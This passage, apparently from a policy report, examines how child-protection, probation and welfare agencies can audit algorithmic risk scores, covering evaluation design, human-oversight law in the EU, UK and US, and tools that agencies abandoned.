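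A risk score can affect the relationship between an official and a client even if nobody mentions it. Viljoen and colleagues report that researchers who observed 69 meetings between probation officers and clients saw an officer use the risk tool to manage the case only once. Clients may notice the score mainly through how often they have to attend and which conditions they must meet.

When the worker does discuss the score, its effect on the client depends largely on the kind of tool. A checklist can give an officer and client something to work on, such as drinking, and a falling total can show the client that the effort is working. But clients may also learn that honest answers add points, which gives them a reason to hold back. A predictive risk model removes that reason, but a caseworker might praise a mother for three clean drug tests and then have to explain why her score is the same.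 These effects are plausible, but researchers would need to compare clients' trust with and without a score to confirm them.

### Sparing low-risk families

Supporters of risk scores can reply that better targeting reduces control, because an agency that knows who is at low risk can leave those people alone. Some evidence from criminal justice supports this. In a 1990 study by Bonta and Motiuk, jails that used a Level of Service checklist moved more of their low-risk inmates to halfway houses than a jail that did not. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, found that tools may lower incarceration rates, but the evidence was weak. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic assessment in 2017. They warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate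 from that of the wider accompanying reforms.

If a child protection agency uses a risk score to target investigations but carries out as many as before, each family that avoids an investigation because of the score is replaced by another. In Allegheny and in the Colorado trial, the share of reports that led to an investigation hardly changed. Targeting can still be an improvement, and in Colorado investigations shifted towards children whose hospital records showed harm.

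The reply is also incomplete, because families who avoid an investigation thanks to their score may lose help. Family B, with a 15% risk, might avoid the stress of an investigation but would also miss the visit that could have cut its risk to 5%. An agency can partly avoid this choice by offering help without an investigation, as Colorado teams do when they send a family visitor. The mother could then get treatment for her depression without defending herself as a parent. This works only if the treatment service has a place for her and she believes that the visitor has come to help.

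## Checking whether a tool has improved decisions

An agency that uses a risk score to decide whom to visit, release or house should want to know whether people end up better off than they would have been without it. The score can help only if it contains information about harm, workers look at it, it changes some of their decisions, and the changed decisions do some good. A manager or inspector can check these conditions in that order.

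### Does the score predict harm?

A developer's accuracy figure normally measures how well a tool predicts the proxy outcome. A system in Copenhagen is an extreme case. Jørgensen and Nissen (2022), in *Making sense of decision support systems in child protection*, studied its development in 2019 and 2020. It was meant to help social workers pick out urgent referrals by analysing the wording. The developers trained it on about 15,000 past referrals that social workers had judged acute or not acute, so a test on further referrals would measure how often the system agreed with social workers. If social workers had regularly underrated reports of neglect, a system that copied the mistake would still do well in the test.

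An auditor needs outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as hospital visits for injuries, linked to scores that workers had not seen, as with the hidden scores in the Colorado trial. The scores need to be unseen because once workers have acted on a score, the outcome partly reflects what they did. An agency without a trial can calculate scores for reports from the year before the launch and track what happened to those children.

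The percentage of correct predictions is a particularly poor measure. About 2% of the children in the Colorado trial went into foster care, so a tool that never predicted foster care would have been about 98% accurate.

The auditor should also recalculate a sample of scores from the original records, since the fault that replaced families' histories with zeros in Allegheny lasted more than a year. Another check is to compare the chance shown on the screen with local outcomes. Suppose the screen gives a 48% chance of going into care for a score of 20, but only 60 of the last 300 children with that score did. The figure on the screen is more than twice the local rate of 20%, and staff need to know that, even if the help those families received explains part of the gap.

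### Do workers look at it?

Even an accurate risk score cannot improve decisions if workers don't use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) describes OneView, a system that the London borough of Barking and Dagenham was introducing in 2020. It combined records from social care, housing, benefits and schools, and produced alerts about people at risk of events such as homelessness within 12 months. Most of the frontline staff interviewed did not value the alerts for children's social care. They doubted the predictions and could not see which facts had produced them. Staff did find the system useful for identifying residents at risk from COVID-19, where it had a narrow purpose and visible risk factors.

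These findings come from the system's first months, and the council says much has changed since, including how it bought the platform. But the council was still developing its evaluation tools after staff started using OneView, which makes it hard to establish later what difference the system made.

To check whether workers used the score, an auditor needs a log of when each worker opened it and when the worker made the decision. A score opened after the decision, to complete the file, cannot have helped the worker decide. Comparing cases where workers opened the score with cases where they did not could mislead, because workers may open it mainly for puzzling reports, and the children in those reports might come to more harm with or without a tool.

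It is fairer to compare all the cases where the score was available with all those where it was hidden. The result is an average that includes workers who ignored the score. In Colorado, teams recorded the score in 73% of the decisions where they could see it, and the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score made no difference in the other 27%, it lowered the index by 0.05 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations, where teams used it.

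### Do decisions change?

The rate at which staff agree with a tool, which managers often report, doesn't show how much the tool influences them, because they may have made the same decisions without it. In Dane County, officials' bail decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 76% of cases when they could see it and in 70% when they could not, so showing it to them accounted for only six percentage points of the agreement.

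Totals can also hide changes in decisions. The Colorado teams investigated the same share of reports with and without the score, but apparently not the same children. The auditor therefore needs the score and the decision for every case, including cases where the score was hidden or did not yet exist.

An agency could also have workers record a provisional decision before they open the score and a final one afterwards. This shows exactly which decisions changed. But people may defend a view once they have written it down, as the Douglas County teams seemed to do, so recording a provisional decision could reduce the tool's influence. Using the method for only a random sample of cases could limit this problem.

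### Do people fare better?

Because nobody visits the families in screened-out cases, most harm to their children never reaches the agency's records. An invented example shows how much this can distort them. Suppose each of 1,000 reports concerns one child:

| | Investigated | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Children reported | 300 | 700 |
| Children in danger | 60 (20%) | 70 (10%) |
| Children in danger whom the agency finds out about | 48 | 14 |
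| Rate of danger in the agency's records | 16% | 2% |

According to these records, investigated children were eight times as likely to be in danger as the others, but they were actually only twice as likely. This makes screening look excellent, although the danger to 56 children went unrecorded.

Hospital records help because a doctor who treats a broken arm records it whether or not a social worker has visited. They miss much neglect and emotional abuse. They also miss children whose parents avoid doctors, so an analyst should check that total hospital visits have not dropped, as Grimon and Mills did. The agency needs a legal basis for linking the records and a reliable way to match names.

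Even with hospital records, comparing closed cases before and after the launch would be a mistake. If the tool sends investigators to children in greater danger, the closed group becomes safer and the investigated group becomes higher-risk, whether or not any child benefits. The auditor should compare everyone who was reported. If households are chosen at random to have visible scores, those with and without visible scores should be alike in everything except the tool, so a difference in later harm is probably due to it.

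Comparing the years before and after a launch cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. Suppose hospital visits for injuries fell from 50 to 40 per 1,000 reported children after a county introduced a score. If they fell from 48 to 41 in a similar county without one, the tool may account for 3 of the drop of 10, and perhaps for none of it. An agency that will not hide scores from anyone can still introduce the tool office by office, in random order, and use the offices still waiting as the comparison.

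Such tests need many cases. If 5% of reported children would otherwise have a hospital visit for an injury and the tool cuts this to 4%, researchers need about 6,700 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They need more if siblings share a decision. A small county that finds no significant effect after a year has learned very little and would do better to pool its data with others.

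Finding out which groups benefit takes far more data still. Black children made up 3.6% of the Colorado trial. The trial would have needed roughly 29 times as many children to detect a difference between the tool's effect on Black children and its effect on other children, if that difference were as large as the tool's overall effect. Agencies often check instead whether a score is equally accurate for each group. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether workers respond to the same score in the same way for each group, or whether the groups benefit equally from what workers do.

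### What the law requires of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk" and requires human oversight of them, among other duties. Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that help probation officers with advice on parole, estimate reoffending for criminal courts, rank applicants for social housing, or help police judge who is in danger of domestic violence. The Act also bans predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

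The Act's list of high-risk uses has no separate entry for child protection. The entry on public services covers eligibility for help that people apply for or receive, which fits a tool for allocating family support better than one for choosing whom to investigate. The entry on potential victims of crime applies only to law enforcement authorities and bodies that support them or act for them. A screening score like Allegheny's could arguably fall outside both entries, so a European child protection agency should get legal advice on whether the duties apply.

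According to the draft, a system that summarises a conversation about eligibility for benefits can be exempt if the official was present and can check the summary. So can a system that collects and sorts records for a probation officer's risk assessment. The Commission reasons that such systems only prepare or support the decision. This reasoning depends on officials having time to check the output, and the experience of English social workers suggests that the time available varies a great deal.

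The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, is that the bodies drafting the technical standards missed two deadlines. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start. A tool that a city introduces in 2027 could therefore run for more than two years before the duties apply.

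artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an online copy of the oversight rule, lists what the people in charge of a system must be able to do. The checks in the second column are suggestions and not part of the law:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Can staff name important facts that the score leaves out? |
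| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Do staff catch wrong scores planted in training cases? |
| Interpret the output correctly | What do staff think a score of 8 out of 20 means? |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | How long does an override take, and how often do supervisors refuse one? |
| Stop the system | Who can switch it off if the scores turn out to be faulty? |

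Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, the agency itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Inspectors will find it much easier to confirm that training took place than that it worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. Douglas County would have passed a checklist on training, although many of its workers did not understand the score.

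#### The United Kingdom

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that solely automated decisions with significant effects used to be generally banned, but are now permitted with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

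A manager can't avoid these rules by having a member of staff click "approve". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and someone who only designed the system does not count as a reviewer. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In mid-November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

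Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality. In 2020, in a case Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's secrecy about the training data as an excuse. A council that buys a risk score has a similar duty to check it for bias, even if the supplier withholds such details.

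#### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test their "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. But states and counties run child protection and most probation services, and the memorandum does not bind them.

The rules that apply to local tools mostly cover the tool rather than the worker using it. A 2019 California law requires pretrial services to validate their risk tools at least every three years and publish information about them. An Idaho law from the same year opened the workings of pretrial tools to public inspection and stopped developers from claiming them as trade secrets. Elsewhere, people who object to a score must rely on general law, such as the ban on discrimination against disabled people.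 These rules help a defence lawyer challenge a bad tool, but they do little for a call screener who has ten minutes to decide and thinks the score is wrong.

### Who is responsible for an error

Critics often object that oversight duties leave the blame with workers who have no power to correct the system. Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed tools and to shift responsibility away from the agencies and developers behind those tools.

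For example, Timothy Byrne in Pittsburgh had no time to find the records behind the score of 19. If he had closed the report and a child had died, the file would have shown that he went against the tool. It would also have shown that the decision was his if he had followed a wrong score and a family had suffered needlessly.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the European rules also place duties on the developer, who has to build a system that people can oversee, and on the agency, which has to supply training, authority and support. If a screener had no time or no access to the records, an inspector should conclude that the agency failed. Removing the worker would also remove a safeguard. In Allegheny, workers investigated most of the families whose scores a technical fault had made too low.

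The reply is good in principle, but it depends on somebody enforcing the agency's obligations. In Europe, nobody can do that under these rules before December 2027, while employers and professional regulators can already discipline a social worker for a bad decision. Green proposes that agencies should have to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. This order seems better, because the agency has to produce the evidence while it can still decide against the tool.

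After an error, it also helps to ask who could have prevented it most easily. Whoever maintained Allegheny's database was best placed to prevent the zeros in it. When Douglas County teams took an 8 for a medium risk, the managers could have prevented the mistake most easily by agreeing on what each score meant. A supervisor who closes a high-scoring report on a hunch, without looking at an available file, is responsible for that decision.

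### Tools that agencies dropped or never finished

In the best-known cases, agencies abandoned tools without measuring whether people were better or worse off with them.

Los Angeles County tested a tool called AURA on past child protection cases. The Chronicle of Social Change, a news site on child welfare, reported that AURA gave its highest scores to 171 children who later died or suffered another serious incident, and to 3,829 who did not. About 96% of its alerts were false, and the county ended the project in 2017. This many false alarms are to be expected when the predicted event is so rare, as with the Latin American model described earlier. That might be acceptable if an alert led only to a second look at the file, but not if it led to an unannounced visit. The county later tried a different model, which highlighted complex investigations for supervisors.

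Illinois stopped using the Rapid Safety Feedback tool in the same year. According to the Chicago Tribune, it had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, and 369 of them a 100% chance. Yet it had not flagged some children who died. The head of the state's child welfare department said it was not predicting the bad cases. An auditor could have found within months that the scores were too high by counting how many of the children given a 100% chance had died or been seriously injured.

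Oregon announced in 2022 that it would drop its screening score and use a Structured Decision Making checklist, the same kind of form that Kentucky uses. The Associated Press reported the decision a few weeks after its investigation of Allegheny's tool raised concerns about race. Oregon's officials hoped the change would reduce racial disparities in investigations, but a checklist can carry disparities too, and they did not compare how children had fared under the two methods in the announcement.

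Copenhagen's system shows how a project can continue without evidence that it improves decisions. Referrals in the city rose by 57% between 2015 and 2019, and managers hoped the system would make assessments quicker and better. One local centre had tried it by the time of the study, but Jørgensen and Nissen describe its benefits as "yet to be realised". They suggest that a promising technology can let an organisation feel it is solving a problem while children's lives stay the same. An agency can guard against this by deciding at the start what result, by what date, would lead it to stop the project.

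In June 2025, MIT Technology Review and its reporting partners published an account of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The developers corrected this in the training data, but when the city tried the model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. This new bias had not shown up in past data, and the city abandoned the model. In early 2026, the Dutch probation service suspended its reoffending tool, OxRec, after government inspectors found errors in it.

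The ten American jurisdictions that received federal money for predictive models in August 2026 can still plan a proper test. They would need to hide the scores for a random group of households from the first day, because few managers will agree to take scores away from half the teams once every team has used them for a year or two.
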